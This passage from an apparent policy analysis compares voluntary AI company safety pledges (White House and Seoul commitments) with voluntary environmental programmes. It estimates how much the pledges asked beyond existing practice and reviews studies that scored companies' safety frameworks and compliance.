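Applied to AI companies, the tariff model describes a race in which each company gains by cutting its safety work while the others continue theirs. If keeping a promise makes a company fall behind its rivals, then keeping it is good evidence of restraint. If the company breaks the promise, its rivals are the natural ones to punish it, but as explained above, they have few good ways to do so.

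The companies may also be playing a quite different game, offering pledges to a government to delay or shape a law. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, trace part of this idea to the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett. On this view, plants join voluntary environmental programmes partly to deter consumers and campaigners from lobbying for stricter regulation.

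This can work because campaigns are costly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to campaigners and that getting it passed would cost them 4. They would campaign, for a net gain of 6. But if the industry first did something voluntarily that was worth 7 to them, the law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they wouldn't campaign. The industry would avoid the law by doing less than the law would have required, and the campaigners would be slightly better off, with 7 instead of 6.

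Pre-empting a law is therefore not necessarily a trick. When a law is likely, the industry has to offer a fairly deep pledge to prevent it. But if the campaign would cost 9 instead of 4, a pledge worth slightly more than 1 is enough. The argument also assumes that campaigners can see whether the industry delivers, because otherwise an empty pledge would work just as well until someone exposed it.

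The counterfactual for a pledge made in a race is what the companies would have done without it, but for a pledge made in a bargain with a government, it also includes the law that might have passed. Companies can therefore comply fully with a pledge that has some depth while the public is still worse off than it would have been under the law. Downs and colleagues' definition of depth does not capture this loss, because in their cases no higher authority could have imposed something stricter.

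The government can punish a breach by passing the law it had held off on. It has tools that no treaty partner has, because companies are subject to domestic law. Zaelke and Higdon list fines, closures and court supervision for companies, and prison for their officers. But the government can use these penalties only to enforce a law, and a new law usually applies to the whole industry. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the burden of failed self-regulation often falls on an industry collectively. A company that breaks its pledge therefore bears only part of the resulting burden, and its rivals bear the rest even if they kept theirs. The threat of legislation may also fade for unrelated reasons, such as an election, and companies that signed to avoid a law then have much less reason to keep their promises.

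The White House pledges, which were to last only until regulations replaced them, fit the bargain at least as well as the race. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) reported that, a year after the first companies signed, an Amazon vice-president said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers. This does not prove that anyone signed to avoid a law, since a company that welcomed regulation could have done and said the same. Lobbying is better evidence of motive, because a company trying to delay regulation can be expected to oppose the law or try to weaken it.

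### What voluntary programmes did in other industries

Voluntary pollution programmes are a better guide to company pledges than arms control, because researchers have compared firms that joined them with firms that did not. The closest parallel is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in the United States in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, says trade associations tend to impose them in industries that people see as unsafe or untrustworthy. Some argue that the chemical companies wanted to head off what the trade journalist Nick Basta called "an avalanche of regulation".

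The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes set no level of emissions. They required members to reduce waste continually, but King and Lenox point out that a member could do this by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

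King and Lenox used emissions reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires from manufacturers, so they did not have to rely on what members said about themselves. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. About 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

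Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by less than 2 for members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported full participation and large cuts.

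Other readings are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. They may also have improved in ways that emissions do not measure, such as accident prevention. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by directing public pressure at companies outside it.

The EPA's own 33/50 programme, which began in 1991, had clearer goals. The agency asked companies to help reduce national releases and transfers of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. The EPA gave them publicity and certificates, but it set no individual targets and did not penalise companies that dropped out. It announced that the country had reached the 50% goal a year early. Since the baseline was 1988, some of the reduction could have come from cuts that companies made before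 the programme began.

Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined the programme. Some of the plants had also made their own commitments to the EPA. Emissions fell, but the fall had no detectable connection with whether a plant had made its own commitment. This comparison is a weak test of the whole programme, because it would have found no effect if the programme had led companies to cut emissions equally at all their plants.

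Other studies were more favourable. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that releases of the targeted chemicals fell significantly after companies joined, and Bi and Khanna found in 2009 that participating plants reduced their emissions. Vidovic and Khanna cite both results and call the effect on companies an open question. That seems fair, so 33/50 cannot support a general claim that voluntary programmes fail.

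The best evidence in favour of such programmes comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A plant that adopts it must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. The organisation strongly encourages outside audits, and certified plants must pass one every year. Setting up and auditing a system costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. But a plant can keep its certificate without showing that it pollutes less, and members that fall short face little punishment under the standard.

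In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined 3,709 American plants, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant spent in breach of clean air rules. Certified plants might have differed from the rest anyway, so Potoski and Prakash first modelled which plants would join, from factors such as their past violations, emissions and inspections, and then estimated the effect of joining. They found that joining reduced time in breach by about 7% of the year, or 25 days.

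The reported averages for the two groups are much closer, at 11.4% of the time for certified plants and 12.5% for the others, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the statistical correction for who joined. The correction is reasonable, and the result held up under several other models, but the 25-day estimate is less direct evidence than a raw difference of that size would be.

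Other research on the standard is encouraging but mixed. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) moved from studying legal compliance to studying environmental performance, at more than 3,000 plants. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, concluded that members on average pollute less and comply better. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) studied American makers of transport equipment and suggested that encouraging adoption might reduce toxic releases from large firms. Some other studies have found no benefit.

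ISO 14001 may have worked where Responsible Care did not because it has both a management system and an outside audit. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the system helps plants that break rules out of ignorance, while the audit deters those that would break them deliberately. Their explanation is consistent with both schools of compliance. The comparison between the programmes is rough, however, because the main ISO study measured breaches of the law and King and Lenox measured emissions. The plants in the ISO study already faced inspections and fines, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if regulation were weaker.

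The American nuclear industry also regulated itself with a regulator behind it. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It twice passed its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification.

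The AI commitments look more like the original Responsible Care than like ISO 14001. They too let companies set many of their own goals, and Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what its signatories did. Researchers studying AI companies also have no equivalent of the EPA's mandatory emissions reports, which King and Lenox needed for their study. An AI company that signed a pledge and changed nothing would therefore be harder to identify than a chemical company that did the same.

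### Ambiguity and lack of capacity in rich companies

Chayes and Chayes would first ask whether a company that fell short had understood its promise and been able to keep it. Ambiguity is a defence for some of the early lapses. In July 2024, Transformer reported that the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The White House wording was so loose that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies", according to the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. But a company with a large legal department can ask the government what a promise means or publish its own reading, so ambiguity is a weaker excuse if it does neither for a year.

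Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for non-compliance when the text names the task. The White House list mentions a model's capacity to copy itself, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it, according to the same report. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might be a precursor. The companies could also argue that the July 2023 scope clause did not yet apply, because they had not released a model more powerful than those it named. They clearly had enough money to test, but they may have lacked good methods, since money does not immediately produce a reliable test. That would excuse a poor test better than it would excuse not testing.

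Lack of time is also a doubtful excuse for a company that sets its own release dates. OpenAI tested GPT-4o internally in one week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, and an insider said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. Chayes and Chayes were thinking of governments that need years to change an economy, whereas OpenAI could have waited another week. If it felt unable to wait because of its competitors, its reason was the temptation that the enforcement school emphasises.

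Smaller companies can more plausibly claim that they lack the capacity to comply. Protecting model weights against skilled hackers is expensive, and start-ups such as Stability AI and Cohere cannot spend as much on it as Google can. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 White House signatories an average score of 17% for weight security, and 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues also note that the promise to protect weights seems inappropriate for signatories that mostly don't develop models. It would be misleading to say that a company with no weights to protect had either broken this promise or kept it.

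But Apple and Meta were also among the 11, and neither is short of money. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so it could say it lacked time. Meta had signed 17 months before. It publishes the weights of many of its models, which makes the promise less relevant to it, though it still has to protect them before release. A zero may also reflect secrecy, since the companies never promised to publish their security arrangements. These scores are therefore poor evidence for either school.

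Even a large, wealthy company can be incapable of keeping a promise because nobody told the right people about it. The staff who sign a pledge may work in public policy, while engineers and product managers decide what to test and when to release. Potoski and Prakash think a management system can correct a similar kind of ignorance, and a company can fix this one cheaply by putting someone in charge of each promise. Ignorance no longer explains the lapse if it continues after outsiders have pointed it out.

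### Which parts of the theory survive

The selection problem applies to companies almost unchanged, and so does the need to measure depth separately from compliance. The link between depth and penalties also applies, but only to promises that are costly to keep, such as promises to delay or withhold a model, and only if executives are not in an assurance game.

The idea of screening needs more revision to fit companies. Treaties may attract states that already behave well, but Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters, which had more to gain from a good name. Signing an AI pledge therefore doesn't by itself show that a company is safer than its competitors, especially when nobody checks. Any comparison with what would have happened without the pledge also has to include laws that the pledge delayed. The most plausible enforcers are governments and independent auditors rather than other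 signatories.

Unspoken fear of retaliation by other states may explain why a state has a perfect compliance record, but AI companies have little to fear from each other when they break a promise. If a company kept a demanding promise, the likely reasons are pressure from governments, customers or staff, or a genuine wish to keep it. If none of these was strong, a promise it kept probably required little of it.

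## How much the pledges asked beyond what companies already did

In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done since. Their answers, published in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), described more red-teaming and watermarking. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reviewed the answers and said it was unclear what the commitments had changed, and whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway.

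Measuring the depth of the pledges means comparing what they asked of companies with what the companies would have done without them. Nobody can observe the latter, so any estimate has to use a substitute for it.

### Four ways to estimate depth

Two methods use the baselines that Downs and colleagues suggested, which are what companies were doing when they signed and the trend before then. The first baseline can make a pledge look shallower than it was, because companies talk to governments before they sign and may change their practices during the talks. EPIC, a privacy organisation, noted in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had announced other efforts on responsible AI only two months earlier.

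This baseline also assumes that companies would have kept up their existing safety work. Competition might have led them to cut it, in which case even a promise to carry on as before has some depth. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition as well as safety. If companies had started to withhold their safety tests too, a duty to publish them would have required more each year, even though it required little at signing.

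Extending the trend from before the pledges accounts for safety work that was already improving, but it requires observations from several dates, and few exist for frontier AI. Safety frameworks had existed for only eight months when the companies met in Seoul.

A third method compares signatories with similar companies that did not sign. A new law or a better way of testing models affects both groups, so the comparison partly removes their influence. But most leading American developers signed at least one of the two texts, which leaves few companies to compare them with. Those that did not sign may also have copied the signatories, so the comparison could miss part of the pledge's effect.

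The fourth method scores companies' policies against an ideal standard. It is by far the easiest to carry out because it does not require estimating what would otherwise have happened. Without that estimate, it measures stringency, or how much a policy requires, rather than depth. If a company has followed a strict policy for years and promises to continue, the policy is stringent, but the promise has no depth unless the company would otherwise have relaxed it. When a company with no policy promises to write a weak one, the promise has some depth but very little stringency.

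### The White House list and practice in July 2023

At least three of the seven companies were red-teaming their models before they signed. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, which looks for unknown dangers as well as known ones. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, a public report on the model's risks, described testing by more than 50 outside experts in fields that included cybersecurity and biological risk. OpenAI had also arranged for the non-profit Alignment Research Center to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, one of the more exotic dangers on the White House list. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published three days before the signing, also described red-teaming.

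The GPT-4 system card also covered the model's limitations and biases and the results of adversarial testing, which is most of what item six requires. Items one and six therefore mainly required OpenAI to do for its next major model what it had done for GPT-4. Because of the July scope clause, the two items would have required the most from a trailing company that surpassed GPT-4 and had no habit of testing or reporting. There is not enough evidence to estimate how much they required of Amazon or Inflection.

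The White House text gives a commercial reason for the first item, red-teaming. The signatories "understand that robust red-teaming is essential for building successful products". If they believed this, they would presumably have done some red-teaming without the pledge, though perhaps less of it on dangers that do not affect sales.

How much the bug bounty item asked beyond existing practice depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI (2023) announced a bounty on 11 April, three months before it signed. But the programme's rules, which TechTarget quoted, excluded model safety issues on the grounds that engineers cannot fix them one at a time like ordinary bugs. A researcher who got ChatGPT to give dangerous advice could report it on a form but would earn nothing. The White House item lists "unsafe behaviors" among the weaknesses that companies should pay people to find, so on a strict reading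 OpenAI had to widen its programme. But under the same sentence, a company could also comply by including its AI systems in an existing bounty, which OpenAI had arguably done. OpenAI's later programme, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private contests on particular harms, such as biological risks in GPT-5.

The information-sharing pledge is harder to assess. Its one example of a shared standard, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was already six months old. The companies also promised to establish or join a forum. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (then Facebook) had helped found one, the Partnership on AI, in 2016, though it was not specifically for frontier safety. After signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta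 later joined. The pledge may well have contributed to its founding. Bommasani thought that working through a body the companies funded themselves might not be in the spirit of the pledge, but that it could let competitors exchange safety information they would otherwise keep to themselves. No public record shows how much the companies told the government about dangerous capabilities before July 2023, so it is unknown how much that part of the pledge added to existing practice.

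Technical standards for recording the origin of images and audio also predate the pledge. Adobe, Microsoft and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021, and it published its first specification in January 2022. The pledge required companies to add an origin record or a watermark to their own systems' output, and to provide a checking tool that they had little commercial reason to build. For companies that generate images or audio, this is probably the deepest commitment on the White House list. Its weakness is that the text sets no deadline for having the watermark ready.

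To protect model weights, the companies pledged to run an insider threat detection programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". That standard depends on what each company already does, so one that guards its other secrets poorly could guard its weights just as poorly and still comply. The companies publish little about their security, so it is unknown how far they fell short of even this standard in July 2023.

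The last two items, on research into societal risks and on using AI for problems such as cancer, set no minimum amount of work. Any company with a small research group on bias and a project on climate change already met both.

### The Seoul text and practice in May 2024

Three of the 16 original Seoul signatories had a safety framework before the summit. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. In its announcement at the end of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government said developers would now publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

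For these three, the promise to publish a framework required nothing new, at least when measured on the day of signing. Google DeepMind's date shows the weakness of that baseline, since a company that expects to make a promise may start keeping it a few days early. Government pressure had also started much earlier. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes how it encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI safety summit, in November 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* instead says that the company's own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Both explanations could be true, and neither depends on the Seoul text.

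The other 13 original signatories had published no framework, so the text required each of them to produce one by February 2025. By December 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks, nine more than on the day of signing. But the first three had appeared over eight months, roughly one every four months after Anthropic's. At that pace, about five more would have appeared by December 2025 without the pledge. The pledge could therefore account for all nine new frameworks if the baseline is the number at signing, but only about four if the baseline is the earlier pace.

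A trend line through three dates is very weak evidence. The first three companies were leading laboratories with unusually strong reasons to write a framework, so adoption might have slowed after them. It might also have sped up as other companies copied them and laws in California and the European Union began to require such documents.

The timing of publication is some of the best evidence that either set of pledges changed what companies did. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, the year of the Paris deadline. Meta published its framework on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit opened, and xAI produced a first version the same month. This is weaker evidence that companies would never have published without the pledges, which may only have led them to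 publish sooner.

Even the promise to halt was not new for Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Repeating the promise to two governments may have made withdrawing it somewhat more embarrassing. The promise was a larger step for companies that had made no such commitment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks, and six of those nine belong to companies that had no framework in May 2024.

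This could be the most demanding provision in either text, but how much it requires depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. Companies also differ in what they would do if a model reached a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some frameworks include deleting the model's weights, while others provide only for pausing its development.

Nine signatories had already accepted the White House list, so the eight practices carried over from it added nothing for them. The commitment to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training" and to share details with governments is too vague to compare with what companies already did. Eight months after the summit, Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, was still asking what it should mean.

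The table gives a judgement of each provision's depth, based on the least a company could do to satisfy it. A provision has no depth for a company that already did that much when it signed, small depth if the company had to extend an existing practice, and moderate depth if it had to create something new.

| Provision | Practice before signing | What the pledge added | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
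| White House 1: red-teaming | Anthropic in 2022; OpenAI and Meta in 2023 | A duty at every major release in scope, with a list of risks | Small for these three; no estimate for the others |
| White House 2: information sharing | NIST framework in January 2023; Partnership on AI | A forum on frontier safety | Small for the forum; no estimate for sharing with government |
| White House 3: weight security | Mostly secret | Access limits, a secure environment, insider-threat detection | No estimate |
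| White House 4: bug bounties | OpenAI in April 2023, excluding model safety | AI systems in a bounty; on a strict reading, unsafe behaviour too | None or small for OpenAI; no estimate for the others |
| White House 5: provenance | An industry specification in January 2022 | Marks on new audio and image systems, and a checking tool | Moderate, but with no start date |
| White House 6: public reports | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card in March 2023 | A report at every significant release in scope | Small for OpenAI; no estimate for Amazon or Inflection |
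| White House 7 and 8: research and social benefit | Varied by company | No set amount | Close to none |
| Seoul: publish a framework | Three of the 16 original signatories | A framework by February 2025 | None for the three; moderate for the other 13 |
| Seoul: halt above the threshold | Anthropic in September 2023 | The same kind of promise from every signatory | None for Anthropic; elsewhere from almost none to large, depending on the threshold |
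| Seoul: reporting and sharing with governments | Mostly private | Public updates, and further detail for governments | No estimate |
| Seoul: eight existing practices | Nine of the 16 had signed the White House list | The same headings with less detail | None for the nine; probably small for the rest |

### Companies that did not sign

Of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, ten also signed the Seoul commitments and six did not, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups. Eight of the ten appear on METR's list of companies with published frameworks, and none of the six does. Three of those eight had frameworks before Seoul. Excluding them, five of the seven remaining Seoul signatories are on the list, compared with none of the six non-signatories.

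The effect may be smaller than it looks, because several of the six companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, do not build the most capable general-purpose models and would have had little to put in a framework. They may have stayed out of the Seoul commitments for the same reason.

Among five Chinese developers, however, signing made no visible difference to whether a company published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai as signatories that had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. The American start-up Magic published its policy in 2024, months before it signed, so at least one company wrote a framework without having promised to.

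Overall safety grades are less useful here because they cover many kinds of conduct that neither pledge mentions, but they do show that signing doesn't guarantee good practice. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gave an F to xAI and Mistral AI, which had signed the Seoul text, and to DeepSeek, which had not.

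### How stringent the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with an ideal standard, in a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 frameworks from companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, rating each from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

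The scoring covered only the frameworks themselves, not system cards, which can show that a company ran a test once but not that it has promised to run it again. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming, for example, counted only if the practice also appeared in its current framework.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write, at 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

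Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54%.

| Dimension, each a quarter of the total | Lowest and highest company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and measuring it | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
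| Reducing risks through safeguards | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |

The study's abstract gives the overall ceiling as 51%. The difference comes from the second dimension, where the ceiling is 28% in the summary and 39% in the detailed results. The 28% is probably a mistake, since it is also OpenAI's score on that dimension. With either figure, a company could score nearly three times the median by copying its peers.

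These scores cannot replace the estimates of depth. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29%, and the nine that published theirs later average 16%. The promise to publish a framework therefore required the least change from the companies whose frameworks are, on average, the most stringent. Cohere's framework scored lowest, but writing it may have changed Cohere's earlier plans more than signing the Seoul text changed Anthropic's.

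The 54% figure is some evidence of how deep a pledge could feasibly have been, because each provision behind it appears in some company's published framework. G42, for example, had promised both outside audits and a formal risk committee, so at least one signatory could have accepted a pledge that required either. This weakens the usual defence of a vague pledge, that nobody could have agreed to more.

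A provision that is feasible for one company may not be feasible for others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is not among the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. Such companies may have useful ideas, or they may promise more because they are less likely to have to keep the promise. A company might also accept any one of these provisions but refuse the full set. Some provisions may only describe what a company already does, so adding them raises its score without changing its conduct.

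The scores have other limits. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process but could not check whether the process is any good, so a company can score well with a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. They also scored only frameworks, which affects the ranking. They put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

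The study's 2026 revision still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the one that replaced it in February 2026. Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It still described the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. If the deadlines prompted these revisions, the added stringency is due to the laws and is little evidence of the pledges' depth.

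A more basic objection is that standards from aviation or nuclear power may be premature for AI. Those industries developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many pumps have failed, but nobody has a comparable record of AI models helping people build weapons, so a numerical limit on that risk might be little more than a guess. Cohere left nuclear risks and self-replication out of its framework for a similar reason, arguing that the research on them was not yet mature.

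Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They call their criteria aspirational and say low scores may be natural for such a young field. They answer that some harms from AI could be irreversible, so companies may not be able to learn from accidents as airlines did.

The objection is much stronger for some criteria than for others. A framework combining the best provisions from all 12 companies would score only 39% on deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it, which suggests that the methods may not exist yet. The same framework would score 75% on governance, but the median company scores 20%. Eight of the 12 frameworks scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Banks have long had both, and AI companies could copy them without any new science.

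## How far companies kept the White House commitments

No official body monitored whether companies kept the White House commitments, so outsiders had to check. In the most thorough check, Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 signatories on what each had publicly documented by 31 December 2024. On average, companies had documented 53.3% of what they had promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

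### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Each indicator quotes a piece of the White House text. The sentence on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had disclosed themselves, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and bounty rules, and did not use leaks, journalism or outside tests. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed, and read those too. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

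The agreement that Wang and colleagues call substantial is weaker than it sounds. About half of the final scores were a yes, and two people who each guessed yes half the time would agree on about half of the scores by chance. Another pair of careful readers could easily have scored a company a few points higher or lower.

A company that did something without disclosing it scored zero, just as if it had done nothing. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any other commitment doesn't prove a breach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. They defend the rule by arguing that the promises were public, that the companies say they support transparency, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. Assuming compliance wherever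 a company disclosed nothing would have been worse, because a company could then have earned full marks by publishing nothing.

The red-teaming scores depend heavily on the rule. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but failed all three red-teaming indicators because it had not described what risks the internal exercises covered or how it organised the external ones. Adobe and Apple also described red-teaming and scored zero. The 35% average for this commitment means that few companies documented the kind of testing the White House described, not that most did no testing.

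The scoring was generous on other indicators. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI passed the indicator for external red-teaming by taking part in one joint exercise. Meta passed the one on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Google passed the indicator on reporting a model's limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, while OpenAI failed it because its much-discussed safety challenges did not amount to a comprehensive description. A pass shows that a company published something relevant, but is little evidence of the work's quality.

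Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, and they treated Phi-4 as Microsoft's. Phi-4 is a small model, so Microsoft could reasonably argue that some of the promises it failed to document did not apply to Phi-4 under the July 2023 scope clause.

### Which companies scored well

| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Passes out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
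| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 or 11 | 46.7% or 36.7% |
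| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 or 11 | 40.0% or 36.7% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13.3% |

Two companies have two scores each because the study is inconsistent. Its summary chart credits Scale AI with sharing safety information with other companies, but its detailed record does not. Palantir's score depends on how one treats its model weights, as explained below.

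The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those who signed that September. These comparisons largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the September signatories' average, which doesn't support the idea that signing early led to higher scores. However, Inflection is a poor test because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by then.

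Forum membership by itself gave each member a pass on two indicators, sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members narrows only from 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it must have other causes. The members are mostly very large companies that have the resources to write long technical reports, and they build the kind of model the White House had in mind.

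Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. In the terms of the treaty debate, the pledge would then have screened companies more than it constrained them. The study was not designed to separate screening from constraint. The AI search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, and some passes rest on even older material. Meta passed the indicators on research into society's problems and on education with 2022 documents about a university partnership on climate change and a free course on deep learning, neither of which the 2023 pledge can have caused.

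### Which commitments scored well

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| 6: public reports | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| 7: research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| 2: information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| 1: red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| 8: help with society's problems | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |
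| 4: bug bounties | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| 3: model-weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 | 11 or 10 |

The overall average gives every indicator the same weight, so public reports count for more than three times as much as bug bounties. If each commitment counts equally instead, the average company scores 49%.

The 92% score for watermarking and provenance is high partly because half of the companies, including Anthropic, Cohere and IBM, passed all four indicators by default. Their flagship models produce no audio or images. Among the eight companies whose models do, the average was about 84%, which is still higher than for any other commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Apple, which scored zero, had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it was doing so.

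Some companies look much more compliant than they were because they passed by default on indicators that did not apply to them. These default passes account for four of Inflection's 11 passes and, in the more generous count, seven of Palantir's 14. Removing the inapplicable indicators lowers the average score across all 16 companies from 53.3% to about 50%.

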